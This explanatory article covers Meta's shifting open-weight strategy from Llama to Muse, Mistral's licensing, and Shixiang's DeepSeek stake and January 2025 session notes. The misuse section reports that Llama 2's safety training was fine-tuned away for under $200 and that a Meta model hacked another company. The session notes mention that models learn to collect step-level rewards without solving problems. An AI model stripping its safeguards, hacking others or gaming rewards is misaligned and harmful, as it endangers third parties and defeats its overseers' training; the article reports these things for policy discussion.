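# Overseas Unicorn on Meta's Llama and the debate over open and closed AI models

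## Overseas Unicorn, its owner and the terms of the debate

Overseas Unicorn (海外独角兽) is a research publication about technology companies, most of them outside China. A "unicorn" is a private company worth more than a billion dollars. The publication's owner, Shixiang (拾象), is a Beijing-based investment firm that buys stakes in the kind of companies the publication covers.

Since 2023 the publication has written mainly about artificial intelligence, and therefore about the industry's dispute over open and closed models. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, is a neural network. Training sets the billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine what the network can do, and anyone who has those numbers can run the model on their own machines. Meta, the owner of Facebook, let the public download the weights of its Llama models for business reasons. OpenAI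 and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models private and charge for access. If free models come close to matching the paid ones, the sellers lose much of their power to set prices, so investors in AI companies have good reason to follow the dispute.

### The publication and the firm

By its own count, Overseas Unicorn has published nearly 200 long studies, including analyses of more than 150 companies. They are free on the Chinese messaging service WeChat. The publication calls itself an "open-source research platform", using "open-source" to mean that an investment firm gives away research that investors usually keep to themselves, rather than to describe code.

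The company reports focus on what an investor would want to know. The one on the image generator Midjourney opened with its ten million users and $100 million in annual revenue. Staff also interview founders and scientists, including Xin Huajian, who helped develop the theorem-proving model DeepSeek-Prover, in June 2025. They publish Chinese versions of interviews that Silicon Valley figures gave elsewhere. In 2024, Li Guangmi, Shixiang's founder and chief executive, recorded four periodic reviews of the race between language-model companies with the business journalist Zhang Xiaojun. The firm now publishes a quarterly survey as well. The podcast released 14 episodes between March 2023 and April 2026.

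The research and the investing overlap. The April 2026 episode introduces its four speakers: Penny co-founded Shixiang and started Overseas Unicorn, Siqi runs content for both, Cage leads AI research and follows private companies, and Feihong covers listed ones. In June 2024 the firm also launched AGIX, a stock index of about 50 AI companies, which the podcast's notes have promoted.

A sentence in Overseas Unicorn may be the staff's own judgement, a translation of what an American executive said, or a remark by a guest at one of Shixiang's private discussions. Readers who quote the publication often fail to distinguish among these. The first podcast episode, cut from a three-hour session on GPT-4, carried a notice that the opinions were the guests' alone. The notes from Shixiang's best-known session, on DeepSeek in January 2025, likewise give the participants' views, as The Low Down's *Why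 Big Techs Didn't Use the DeepSeek Approach* points out above its English excerpts.

Little public information exists about the firm itself. The fullest account is a profile in an investor directory, F4 Fund's *Shixiang Capital*, which draws on press reports and the firm's website. According to the profile, Li joined the technology team of Sequoia China, one of the country's best-known venture investors, after graduating in 2015, and founded Shixiang in late 2019. His clients are Chinese internet companies and entrepreneurs who want stakes in foreign technology firms. Instead of backing start-ups in their first years, Shixiang buys into large private companies. It has put more than $1 billion into over 20 of these, including ByteDance, SpaceX and Epic Games. These details are plausible but rest on the directory alone. The profile does not list Anthropic as a holding, because Li has discussed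 it only as part of a model portfolio.

### Shixiang's stake in DeepSeek

The holding most relevant to the debate over open models is DeepSeek, a Hangzhou laboratory that publishes the weights of its models. In June 2026 DeepSeek completed its first sale of shares to outsiders, worth about RMB 51 billion. Shixiang reportedly put in about RMB 1.5 billion, compared with 10 billion from the internet company Tencent and 20 billion from DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. These figures come from press reports. 叶 (2026), in *510亿元！DeepSeek融资消息引关注，梁文锋为何选择了他们？*, asked Tencent and several other investors to confirm the reports but got no answer.

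The size of the whole round is better established. Caixin's *DeepSeek Reaches $52 Billion Valuation in Round Backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026) reported that DeepSeek raised about RMB 50 billion at a post-money valuation of more than RMB 350 billion, based on a regulatory disclosure by a luggage maker that had invested indirectly. At that valuation, RMB 1.5 billion buys roughly 0.4 percent of the company.

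Shixiang invested again in the autumn, when DeepSeek raised about RMB 100 billion more. In November 杨 (2026), in *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地*, found in the company registry that a Shixiang fund owns 3.3479 percent of the partnership that holds the new investors' shares. The registry gives no price for this stake, but the investment firm Monolith holds 7.174 percent and its fund put in about RMB 7.5 billion, so a proportional estimate for Shixiang is about RMB 3.5 billion. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？*, cites other media for a total of RMB 105.5 billion, which gives nearly the same estimate. DeepSeek has not commented on the amounts.

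Some of this money comes from outside investors. Two listed Chinese games companies disclosed commitments to the same Shixiang fund, RMB 650 million from Century Huatong and a planned RMB 100 million from Perfect World, according to 科创板日报's *DeepSeek，千亿融资追踪，LP称仍在动态变化* (2026). Shixiang still stands to gain if DeepSeek's value rises, because a fund manager normally earns fees and a share of the profits.

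It will also have to wait for that gain. 动察Beating's *DeepSeek融资1000亿，距离上市更近一步* (2026) reports that most outside investors accepted a five-year lock-up, which ties up first-round shares until 2031. They reportedly have no votes either. If those terms are right, Shixiang has no formal say in whether DeepSeek keeps publishing its weights, and could not quickly sell its stake if DeepSeek stopped.

Li convened the DeepSeek session on 26 January 2025, according to ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek the View from China*, which includes a translation of the notes. That was almost seventeen months before DeepSeek's first funding round closed. At the time, Liang's hedge fund paid for DeepSeek and the company took no outside money, so nobody at the session could have been promoting a DeepSeek holding on Shixiang's behalf. What the firm has written about open models since April 2026, when DeepSeek began to look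 for investors, calls for more caution.

Liang chose the investors himself, and according to 动察Beating, funds that he did not know and that lacked a strong name were shut out of the deal. A widely read publication that took DeepSeek seriously early on may have helped Shixiang get in. This is a guess, but if it is right, the research had commercial value well before the firm owned any shares.

Shixiang's interests don't all favour openness either. If the directory is right about its other holdings, Shixiang owns part of ByteDance, whose main Doubao models are closed, and part of SpaceX, which took over Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026. A reader can reasonably suspect that the firm wants AI companies in general to do well. The case for suspecting that it favours open ones is weaker and rests mostly on DeepSeek.

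### Open-weight models and the Llama licence

Llama is the usual example of an open-weight model. Users can download the weights, run the model offline, train it further on their own data (fine-tuning) and sell what they build with it. Many organisations have built on Llama. The European Open Source AI Index, which grades models by how much their makers disclose, lists systems from Nvidia, the Allen Institute for AI and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence that started from Llama weights. Meta does not release the training data, so nobody outside the company can rebuild the model or check whether the data included the questions in a benchmark.

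Meta licenses the weights under its own contract, the Llama Community License. Under the contract's most famous clause, a company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before a Llama version came out must ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta may refuse. A start-up that grows past the limit later keeps its rights to that version. Very few companies are that large, but they include Meta's most direct rivals, such as ByteDance with TikTok and Tencent with WeChat.

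Other terms apply more widely. An acceptable-use policy bans uses such as weapons development and unlicensed medical practice. Products must display "Built with Llama", and since Llama 3 the name of any distributed derivative model must begin with "Llama". A user who sues Meta claiming that Llama infringes their intellectual property loses the licence. Meta does not license the versions that process images as well as text, which include every released Llama 4 model, to individuals or companies based in the European Union, although they may use products that others have built with these models.

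These restrictions are why critics refuse to call Llama open source. The Open Source Initiative, the American nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, objected within days of Llama 2's release in 2023. Its definition bars licences from discriminating against persons or groups, as the 700-million clause does, or against fields of use, as the acceptable-use policy does. In October 2024 the organisation added a definition for AI, which also requires the complete training code and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Llama does not meet that definition either. Meta replied that there is no single definition of open-source AI and that the older software definitions do not fit models that cost so much to train.

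Liesenfeld (2025), writing for the European index about the French company Mistral, uses a harsher term for the practice, "open-washing". Mistral had released the weights of a large model but not its data. Liesenfeld argues that nobody can properly evaluate such a model or test whether it complies with the law, and that the publicity it attracts comes at the expense of smaller projects that do disclose their data. The same criticism applies to Llama, though how much it matters depends on the user. A start-up in California that wants a cheap model to build on will hardly notice the missing data or the user limit. The missing data will matter immediately to a researcher who wants to know why the model behaves as it does, and a company in Paris may not be able to use Llama 4 at all.

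### Fully open and closed models

Liesenfeld's example of real openness is Apertus, a family of models from the Swiss AI Initiative, which is a programme of Swiss public universities and research institutes. Users can download the weights, the training code and the means to reconstruct the training data. They can change any of it, retrain the model from scratch if they can pay for the computing, and sell the result under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that sets no limit on the size of the customer.

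People disagree about which models count as fully open. *人工智能时代的开源与闭源技术模式探讨* (郑 and 李, 2025), a survey in the bulletin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, divides open models into fully open ones, with code, data and weights, and partly open ones, with the data held back. It classes Llama 2 and 3 as partly open and BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, as fully open, but the European index has called BERT the "original sin" of open-washing. Meta and most of the press call any model with downloadable weights "open source", and many Chinese writers use the word 开源 the same way.

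Claude, Anthropic's model, is closed. Customers use it through an app or through a programming interface that charges by the amount of text. They can steer it with instructions, documents and software tools, but they cannot download the weights or alter them freely. They may sell a product that sends requests to Claude, and they own the output under Anthropic's commercial terms, but they may not use the service to develop a competing model. Anthropic can raise the price, retire a version or refuse a customer. It does not offer Claude in China, and since September 2025 it has also refused companies under majority Chinese ownership wherever they operate. For many of Overseas Unicorn's readers, a downloadable model may therefore be the only American one they can build on without asking permission.

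郑 and 李 write that companies keep models closed to control the data and user feedback, which lets them improve the model in a loop that outsiders cannot copy, and to give business customers stable versions. However, outsiders cannot examine a closed model for bias or security holes. Open release lets more people inspect the model and speeds up repairs, but it also makes the model available to people who would misuse it, and its makers have to find something else to sell. 郑 and 李 mention support contracts and cloud services.

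Keeping a model's weights private does not fully protect it, because developers can train a weaker model on its outputs, a technique known as distillation. A developer sends the stronger model many questions, records the answers and trains the weaker model to produce similar ones, all without access to the stronger model's weights. DeepSeek did this publicly with its own R1 model in January 2025, using R1's answers to train smaller versions of Llama and of Alibaba's Qwen, and released the resulting models for others to build on.

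## Why Meta released Llama's weights, and how its position changed

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, gave his reasons for releasing Llama in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, an essay published with Llama 3.1 in July 2024. Three months earlier, he had answered harder questions from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Mark Zuckerberg*, an interview timed for the release of Llama 3. The essay makes a more polished case for release, but he gave most of his conditions for it in the interview.

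### Zuckerberg's case

The essay begins with Unix, an operating system that the big computer makers once sold in their own closed versions. Linux, a free alternative that anyone could modify, was at first only cheaper, but so many programmers improved it that it overtook the closed versions. It now runs most cloud servers and, inside Android, most phones. Zuckerberg expected language models to develop the same way. He thought developers would prefer a model they could adapt to their own data and keep using whatever its maker did next. He also estimated that running Llama 3.1 cost about half as much as running GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model.

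Llama resembles Linux less than the comparison suggests. A programmer who fixes a fault in Linux can send the fix back, and the next version can include it. A company that fine-tunes Llama on its own documents has nothing comparable to send, and Meta alone paid to train each new Llama. Zuckerberg partly conceded this to Patel when he said that outsiders could improve a released model only so far before they needed the next generation.

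Outsiders can, however, share the software around a model, such as programs that run it faster on cheaper chips. Meta had a precedent in the Open Compute Project, through which it had published the designs of its servers, network switches and data centres. The industry adopted them, suppliers made the parts in larger volumes, and the lower prices saved Meta billions of dollars. Zuckerberg told Patel that Meta might spend $100 billion or more on AI over time, so a 10 percent saving from other people's improvements could be worth as much as the whole Open Compute effort.

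Zuckerberg's most heartfelt reason was his experience with Apple. Meta reaches most of its users through phones whose software Apple or Google controls, and Apple had repeatedly blocked features that Meta wanted to launch. He did not want a handful of AI companies to gain the same power over him. That was a reason for Meta to build its own model. To explain why it should also give the model away, he argued in the essay that if only Meta used Llama, nobody else would write tools for it or tune chips to it, and it would end up like the closed versions of Unix.

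Giving Llama away was also easier for Meta because it earns nearly all its revenue from advertising. A free Llama did not undercut its sales the way a free GPT-4 would have undercut OpenAI's. Zuckerberg also thought that releasing any one model gave away little, because the leading labs were so closely matched.

The first part of the safety argument was that more people can examine an open model, so they should find its accidental faults sooner. The second part, about deliberate misuse, was that if everyone has models of roughly the same generation, governments and large companies can keep criminals in check because they can run the models on far more computers. Zuckerberg told Patel that his bigger worry was an untrustworthy government or company having much stronger AI than everyone else.

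Zuckerberg told Patel that he had not committed to releasing everything, and that he would stop if a model's abilities changed qualitatively and Meta could not mitigate the harm. Asked whether he would open a model that had cost $10 billion, he answered, "As long as it's helping us then yeah." He said it would not help if the model became "more of the product itself" instead of a component like a database, because Meta would then be turning its own product into a commodity. In April 2024 he did not think this had happened.

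Outsiders often explain Llama with a rule that the software writer Joel Spolsky popularised in 2002: companies try to lower the price of things people use alongside their product. Meta's product is attention, which it sells to advertisers. Cheap models give its users more to look at and its advertisers better tools, and they reduce the income of OpenAI and Google, which compete with Meta for users and researchers. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. ‘restrictions’*, describes a similar result, in which Llama brought Meta influence over developers while its rivals took more of the revenue.

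The idea that Meta released the weights because it wanted cheap models is an inference from the company's position, though Zuckerberg's own remarks fit it well enough. It is useful mainly because, unlike his more public-spirited reasons, it predicts that Meta would lose interest in openness once it had a model worth selling, or once somebody else was giving good models away.

### From Llama 1 to Llama 4

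| Date | Model | Access |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Llama 1 | Weights for approved researchers only; leaked within about a week |
| July 2023 | Llama 2 | Weights, with commercial use allowed |
| April 2024 | Llama 3 | Weights |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 | Weights, including a version with 405 billion parameters |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 | Weights of two models; a larger third never appeared |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark | Closed |
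| August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | Weights, under Apache 2.0 |
| October 2026 | Muse Spark Open | Weights, under a restricted licence |
| By October 2026 | Muse Wonder | Closed |

The strategy was going well up to Llama 3.1. Zuckerberg told Patel that the smallest Llama 3 was nearly as powerful as the largest Llama 2, and the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 came close to GPT-4o on many tests. Based on these results, he forecast in the July 2024 essay that Llama models would be the most advanced in the industry from 2025.

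Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, on 5 April 2025, and advertised Maverick's second place on LMArena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the one the public could download. LMArena said this was not what it expected of model makers, changed its rules and tested the public version, which ranked around 32nd.

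At the same time, a more serious accusation spread that Meta had trained the models on test questions. A Meta executive who has since left denied it, saying "that's simply not true and we would never do that" (Fortune, 2026). The denial may well be correct, since tuning a model to please voters is different from training it on test questions. But Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, told the *Financial Times* in January 2026, after leaving the company, that the team had fudged the results a little by using different models for different tests.

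The forecast would have failed even without the dispute. Meta never released Behemoth, the much larger model it had announced as the strongest in the family, and no Llama 5 followed. A year later, Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) described a middling reception for the Llama family among users and on independent rankings.

None of this affected Meta's advertising income or its dispute with Apple, so most of Zuckerberg's reasons still held in the spring of 2025. His comparison of Llama to Linux had weakened the most. It depended on developers adopting Llama as the standard, and by then they could download strong models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, often on less restrictive terms.

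### The turn to closed models

In *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter Meta published on 30 July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source" because much more capable AI would raise new safety concerns. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*, read this as a sign that Meta might be preparing to retreat from open source. But Zuckerberg had already given Patel the same warning fifteen months earlier.

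The same day, Zuckerberg told investors in Meta's *Second Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025) that his thinking had not changed much and that Meta would go on sharing leading open models. But he added that some models were becoming too large for most outsiders to run, and that releasing those might mainly help competitors. This was a newer concern, since a year earlier he had argued that a release gave away no great advantage. That argument, a commercial one, is the only one of his original reasons that had clearly weakened by the summer of 2025.

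A month before the letter and the call, Meta had set up a new research team, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and spent heavily on hiring for it. In April 2026 it launched the team's first model, Muse Spark, without releasing the weights. Meta used the model in its own apps and offered outside access only to selected partners. Fortune (2026) pointed out that this made Muse Spark even more proprietary than the models of Meta's rivals, which anyone could pay to use. Meta said it hoped to open later versions.

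In July, Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 and a programming interface for developers. According to an article reposted by Jewish World Review, the company had begun to favour proprietary models it could charge for. Meta had not been in the business of selling access to its models in 2024, so giving them away had cost it little. Its new position is close to the exception Zuckerberg had described to Patel, in which the model becomes the product.

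The change was consistent with his wish to be free of other companies' platforms, because a closed model of its own protects Meta from OpenAI just as well as an open one. Meta could also still benefit from the savings without contributing a model. Programmers were still making open models cheaper to run, and although much of that work now centred on Chinese models, the resulting software is free for anyone to use. The change most weakened the argument about concentrated power, since for a few months Meta was releasing no new model that could offset anyone's lead.

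### The partial return

On 10 August 2026 Meta released weights again, this time for Muse Glimmer, a small model with 30 billion parameters distilled from Muse Spark. According to SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-weights Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026), Meta's engineers compressed the model from about 55 gigabytes of memory to under 20 so that it runs on a good home computer. Its Apache 2.0 licence is less restrictive than any Llama licence was.

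Meta published an accompanying essay of about 6,500 words, *The Future is for Everyone*, in which Zuckerberg now made the balance of power his central concern. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he wrote, that person would win in court even when wrong, but if everybody had one, justice would be fairer than it is today. He applied the same reasoning to hacking, business and government, and concluded that the most dangerous course would be for leading labs to train powerful models and keep them for themselves. He promised only that Meta would "resume releasing some open source models soon".

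The essay also has a stronger national theme than the one from 2024. Zuckerberg wanted American open models to be the best in the world, opposed restrictions on foreign ones, and asked Washington to loosen the rules on training data and to protect distillation. Nolan suggests that Meta also had business motives, because its recent models had fallen short of those from OpenAI and Anthropic and its investors needed reassurance. The advertising trade site PPC Land noticed that the essay never mentions advertising, although the advertising business was one of Zuckerberg's best reasons for openness in 2024. He now proposed auctioning computing power to people who want more than the free service provides.

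In a passage that is hard to reconcile with the rest, Zuckerberg wrote that rivals copy innovations within months and that "even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable". The closeness of the race, which in 2024 had meant that Meta lost little by releasing a model, now made even a short lead valuable. That is a reason for Meta to hold back its newest model and release the previous one.

Meta has since done more or less that. In August it promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) interpreted this as meaning within a few weeks. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced the release on 15 October, a little over nine weeks after the promise. The model has 816 billion parameters, of which it uses 42 billion at a time,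 and Meta demonstrated it on two Apple desktop computers.

Meta therefore kept its promise, with two qualifications. According to *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* (Riley, 2026), Meta gave version 1.2 extra safety training before release, because a downloaded copy runs without the guardrails of Meta's own services. The licence is also stricter than Glimmer's. A company with more than $20 million in yearly revenue needs a separate agreement before it sells the model as a hosted service, and Meta forbids military and critical-infrastructure uses. Even in Meta's published benchmark results, several Chinese open models did better at coding.

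By then Meta also had a stronger model, Muse Wonder, which it kept closed. Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, said the company generally does not open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons. Kitson contrasts this with Zuckerberg's warnings about competitors who keep their best models secret. The contradiction is smaller than it sounds if Meta offers Muse Wonder to the public in its products, as it did with Muse Spark. Still, users who can reach a model only through Meta's products have no more power over Meta than Claude customers have over Anthropic.

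Wang expects open models to dominate the industry and wants their development to be centred in the United States. This adds an appeal to national interest to Meta's old ecosystem argument, and it is probably Meta's best remaining reason for releasing anything. There may also be a regulatory reason. Kitson notes that the European Union's AI Act exempts truly open-source models from some documentation duties if they pose no systemic risk. Glimmer could plausibly qualify, but Muse Spark Open looks much less likely to because of its banned uses and revenue limit.

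The commodity reading fits these three years fairly well. Meta closed its models when it had something to sell and Chinese labs were already supplying free ones. The reading does not easily explain Meta's return to open releases in August, unless Meta is giving away its second-best model to put pressure on rivals' cheaper products while charging for its best. That would be a sensible strategy, but Meta has not described its plan that way.

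### Mistral, without an advertising business

Unlike Meta, the French company Mistral has no other business to fund its open models. Arthur Mensch founded it in 2023 with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, who had both worked on the first Llama at Meta. The founders made their case for openness in *Bringing open AI models to the frontier*, a post published with their first model that September. Like Zuckerberg, they cited Linux as an example. They argued that a community of outside developers was the best protection against censorship and bias, and that open models could offer an alternative to a few dominant American suppliers. They said in the same post that they would also sell proprietary models.

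Mistral has since kept changing which models it releases openly and which it keeps closed. It released its first small models under Apache 2.0, but kept the first Mistral Large closed in February 2024 and sold it partly through Microsoft. Anyone could download Large 2 that July, but companies needed a paid licence to run it commercially on their own machines. Mistral Medium 3, released in May 2025, was closed again. That December, Mistral released Large 3 under Apache 2.0. The same month, it released a coding model, Devstral 2, but barred companies with more than $20 million in monthly revenue from using the main version.

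Mistral makes its money by selling businesses and governments hosted access, models adapted to their needs, and help running models on their own premises. A bank that won't send its records to an American cloud is paying partly for downloadable weights. But every free model also competes with Mistral's paid ones, a problem Meta did not have in the Llama years. Mistral has gone back and forth on how permissive its licences are, and it seems to be working out, model by model, how much it can give away.

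Competition may have pushed Mistral towards giving away more. Once Chinese labs were offering large models free, a research-only licence on a model of similar quality would have deterred customers without protecting much revenue. In October 2026 Mistral released the weights of its largest model, the trillion-parameter Large 4, which Kitson describes as a challenge to Chinese dominance among open models. Meta declined to release the weights of its best model that same month. Whether a company has an advertising business evidently does not determine whether it releases its weights.

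### The misuse objection

The strongest objection to all these releases is that once people have copied the weights, the developer can't block criminals' accounts, add a filter or withdraw the model, as a company can when it finds criminals using its closed model.

In 2024, Patel told Zuckerberg that developers fine-tune a model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the refusals away. "That's true," Zuckerberg replied, adding that most people would use the model as it came. In *BadLlama* (2023), Gade, Lermen and colleagues had already removed the safety training from a version of Llama 2 for less than $200 while keeping its general abilities.

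Licences also give developers little control over how people use a released model. Meta prohibited military use of Llama, but Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to China's army had built a military intelligence tool on an early version. Meta called the use unauthorised but had no way to take the model back.

Zuckerberg's main answer is still that defenders will have more computing power than attackers. This is at least plausible for hacking, because a defender can use the same model as an attacker to find a hole and patch it first. He cites companies that had recently relied on open models this way. He also proposed that labs give the government unfinished versions of new models, so that engineers could start repairing critical systems before a release. The timing of his argument was awkward because one of Meta's own models had hacked another company days before, as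 Chan and Ortutay (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*.

Biological threats are harder to defend against, because nobody can patch a human body as fast as a server. When Patel asked whether bioweapons might not follow the pattern of software, Zuckerberg said that he did not know. Meta's August 2026 essay suggests measures including controls on the physical materials and faster approval of new treatments. In it, Zuckerberg also observed that such attacks have been possible for decades and have rarely happened. If harmful examples began to emerge, he wrote, "then we should adjust our strategy". That policy is reasonable for a closed model, but with an open one Meta could apply it only to the next release.

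Meta has at least made its release decisions more formal. In 2024 Patel wished that the company would write down in advance which findings would stop a release, and Zuckerberg called this a fair point. Meta now has a written framework with thresholds, which it says Muse Spark Open met. Zuckerberg has also said that Meta's independent directors will approve the safety criteria and review each release against them. These steps improve how Meta decides whether to release a model, but it still can't reverse a release.

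Another approach, which Zuckerberg had mentioned to Patel as a possible mitigation, is to leave dangerous knowledge out of the model. Fine-tuning can easily undo a refusal because the model still has the knowledge. If the model never learned the material, an attacker has to find it and teach it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by removing text related to biological threats from the training data of fairly small models. The filtering did little harm to other abilities, and the models resisted 10,000 steps of further training on such text, though they could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt.

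The method probably works better for biology than for hacking. Knowledge of how to make a pathogen more dangerous is specialised, and most customers would never miss it. The ability to break into computers probably depends much more on general programming skill, which a lab could not remove without ruining the product.

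## What Overseas Unicorn and Shixiang have argued

Searches of the open web turn up no Overseas Unicorn article on Llama, Zuckerberg or Mistral, though the publication may have posted some on WeChat. Its best-known contribution to the debate over open models is its notes from a session on DeepSeek that Li Guangmi convened in January 2025, six days after DeepSeek released R1. R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of intermediate working before it answers. Anyone could download R1, unlike OpenAI's o1, which was the first model to work this way.

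Shixiang's stated position is more about capability than openness. According to F4 Fund's summary of the investment thesis on the firm's website, intelligence is the most important variable of this technology cycle, and the abilities of the leading models create most of the value in AI labs. An investor who believes this will mostly want to invest in whichever lab is ahead, whether its models are open or closed.

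### The January 2025 session

Several dozen researchers, investors and engineers attended the discussion. Shixiang's staff wrote it up, and Zhang Xiaojun, then at Tencent News, lightly edited the article and published it the next morning. The article states that the discussion does not represent the position of any person or institution, and it does not name the participants.

The notes also record differing views. One participant called OpenAI's plan to spend $500 billion on data centres a lifeline that the company had thrown itself. Another thought the sum made sense because frontier research involves so much trial and error.

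Most English readers know the session through ChinaTalk, which translated most of the notes within two days but kept the technical part for subscribers. *A High Level Closed-Door Session Discussing DeepSeek* (Cosmia Nebula, 2025) translates that part and includes the Chinese original below it. Both English versions reverse one of the main arguments. They have open models that "can implement everything closed-source models do", whereas the original says that closed labs can redo everything found in open models, which favours the closed labs.

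ChinaTalk also made a smaller translation error in what it presented as the session's core conclusion. In its translation, questions about computing power "will remain" in the long run. According to the original Chinese, DeepSeek's success will have no long-run effect on computing power, though in the short run everyone will look for ways to be more efficient. According to both versions, demand was strong and every lab was short of chips.

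### Why chasing is cheaper

The participants asked how a small company had caught up so fast. They answered that AI abilities advance like a step function, staying roughly level until somebody finds a new method and then jumping. An explorer uses computing on all the attempts that fail before one works, while a chaser uses it mainly to reproduce the successful one. If an explorer has to try ten approaches that each need the same amount of computing, a chaser can reach the same step with about a tenth of the total. The notes also give the figure of a tenth, but without a derivation.

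Labs that are catching up also know what to aim for. Those that set out to match o1 knew that long reasoning worked and could look for words that signal it in a model's intermediate text. One participant thought that getting from o1 to R1 had still been hard, but that having a sense of direction made the work much easier.

Reasoning was also relatively easy to catch up on, since it needed better data and training but little change to the model's architecture. The participants expected more trouble with very long documents, or with images and sound, where a lab trying to catch up would have to start from nothing. One participant doubted that R1 had made models more capable. A simple way to improve a model's answers is to ask it the same question 32 times and take the most common reply. This participant thought R1 did no better than that method for the computing it used, and had only replaced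 many parallel attempts with one long one.

Chasing still takes a fair amount of hardware. A lab exploring a new direction might achieve no more with 10,000 chips than with 1,000, but with 100 it would probably fail because each experiment would take too long. The participants, who said they were relying on public information, estimated that DeepSeek had 10,000 older A100 chips and perhaps 3,000 H800s. They dismissed a claim by the head of the data company Scale AI that it had 50,000. They also pointed out that many tricks that save computing on 2,000 chips stop working on 10,000, where keeping the system stable matters more. DeepSeek's efficiency was therefore partly a result of its size, and a larger lab could not copy all of it.

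One participant said that quantitative trading was, in a sense, DeepSeek's business model, because the profits of Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund let the lab treat revenue as a low priority. Meta's advertising had done the same for Llama. Both models were cheap partly because catching up costs less than leading, and partly because their owners had other income. A lab without such income might be unable to give away equally good models for long.

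### The case for closed models

The original argument, which the English translations reversed, is that open research lowers closed labs' costs. When DeepSeek publishes a way to train a model more cheaply, OpenAI can use it too, but OpenAI publishes much less in return. According to the notes, participants had heard that Meta was still reproducing DeepSeek's work and had not yet changed its long-term plans because of it. Meta was then the leading American publisher of open weights, so the example shows that open labs also use one another's work.

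Absorbing others' methods does more to keep a closed lab at the frontier than to protect its profits. If all the labs adopt the same cost-saving method, competition will probably force them to pass much of the saving on to customers. A closed lab benefits most when it combines the borrowed method with something others can't borrow, such as a larger model or better training data.

The participants also made a more technical argument about distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher model's answers. They said that the student's answers become less varied and that it cannot surpass the teacher. They added that it picks up the teacher's habits without learning why they work, which could leave its developers stuck when the next method arrives. One participant said nobody would overtake OpenAI this way.

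To go further, a lab needs reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The participants said that in R1's training, the model attempted each problem 16 times and a program checked the results. This works only if the model is already good enough to succeed occasionally, because if all 16 answers are wrong, there is nothing to reward. The method also needs problems with checkable answers, which is why labs began with mathematics and programming. Rewarding good intermediate steps might help with harder problems, but the participants warned that models learn to get these rewards without solving the problems.

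DeepSeek combined the two techniques. According to the notes, it first used reinforcement learning to produce an internal model, then had that model generate training examples. It fine-tuned its base model on 800,000 examples, of which 600,000 involved reasoning, and finished with a round of training on human preferences. Some participants were most surprised by R1-Zero, an experimental version that had learned to reason at length without worked examples to imitate. One participant thought this might be the right direction, and that labs might do better not to start from o1-style data.

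The claim that a distilled model cannot surpass its source therefore holds only for a lab that stops at imitation. According to the notes, small models distilled from R1 improved a great deal after reinforcement learning. A lab that is behind could use distillation to get close to the frontier, then train further with reinforcement learning on its own problems with checkable answers. In subjects without such problems, this limit is harder to overcome, and one participant thought distillation impossible there.

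The participants were more worried that Chinese labs would keep following. A lab that follows can skip the exploration but, as one participant put it, will only ever be chasing. They estimated that China was three to nine months behind the United States, rather than the two years outsiders had assumed, and ahead in some respects. But OpenAI had introduced reasoning, and they expected the next gap to depend on who came up with the next idea as important as that. They concluded that a lab's vision matters more than its technology, which Zhang used as her headline.

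That conclusion is hard to test, because almost any successful lab looks visionary afterwards. The narrower claim, that a lab doesn't learn to find the next method by copying the last one, is more useful. But it applies to open and closed labs alike, since DeepSeek could explore new methods while publishing its weights and a closed lab could spend years chasing its rivals.

The last argument for closed models was that developers had not moved to DeepSeek in large numbers as of January 2025. Leading closed models followed programming instructions more reliably. Anthropic had also trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet specifically to use software tools, which DeepSeek had not yet done with its own models. This training made Claude much better suited to agents, which are programs that carry out a task over many steps. Anthropic had also spent more time on safety, which the participants thought DeepSeek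 would have to consider if it wanted lasting acceptance in Europe and America.

For simpler uses, however, one participant said that DeepSeek's older V2 model already met every need of people building applications, and that R1 added little and sometimes failed at tasks the system had previously handled correctly. Others expected open and closed models to coexist, with universities and small labs choosing DeepSeek first and cloud companies selling both.

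### The margin argument

The participants' main commercial argument for open models was that these models control profit margins across the whole market. If an open model can do 95 percent of what a closed one does, they said, customers who find the closed one too expensive will use the open one. An open model could therefore hold down OpenAI's prices even if few customers switched, as long as they could credibly threaten to.

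How far it holds them down depends on V, the value of a solved task to the buyer. On each attempt, the buyer expects to gain V times the model's success rate, minus the price. The closed model is the better purchase when V times the difference in success rates exceeds the difference in price.

Suppose an open model completes 65 percent of a buyer's programming tasks and a closed one completes 85 percent, but the open model costs a tenth as much. If the closed model costs c per task and a completed task is worth V to the buyer, the closed model adds an average of 0.20V in value per task and 0.9c in cost. It is the better choice when V exceeds 4.5c.

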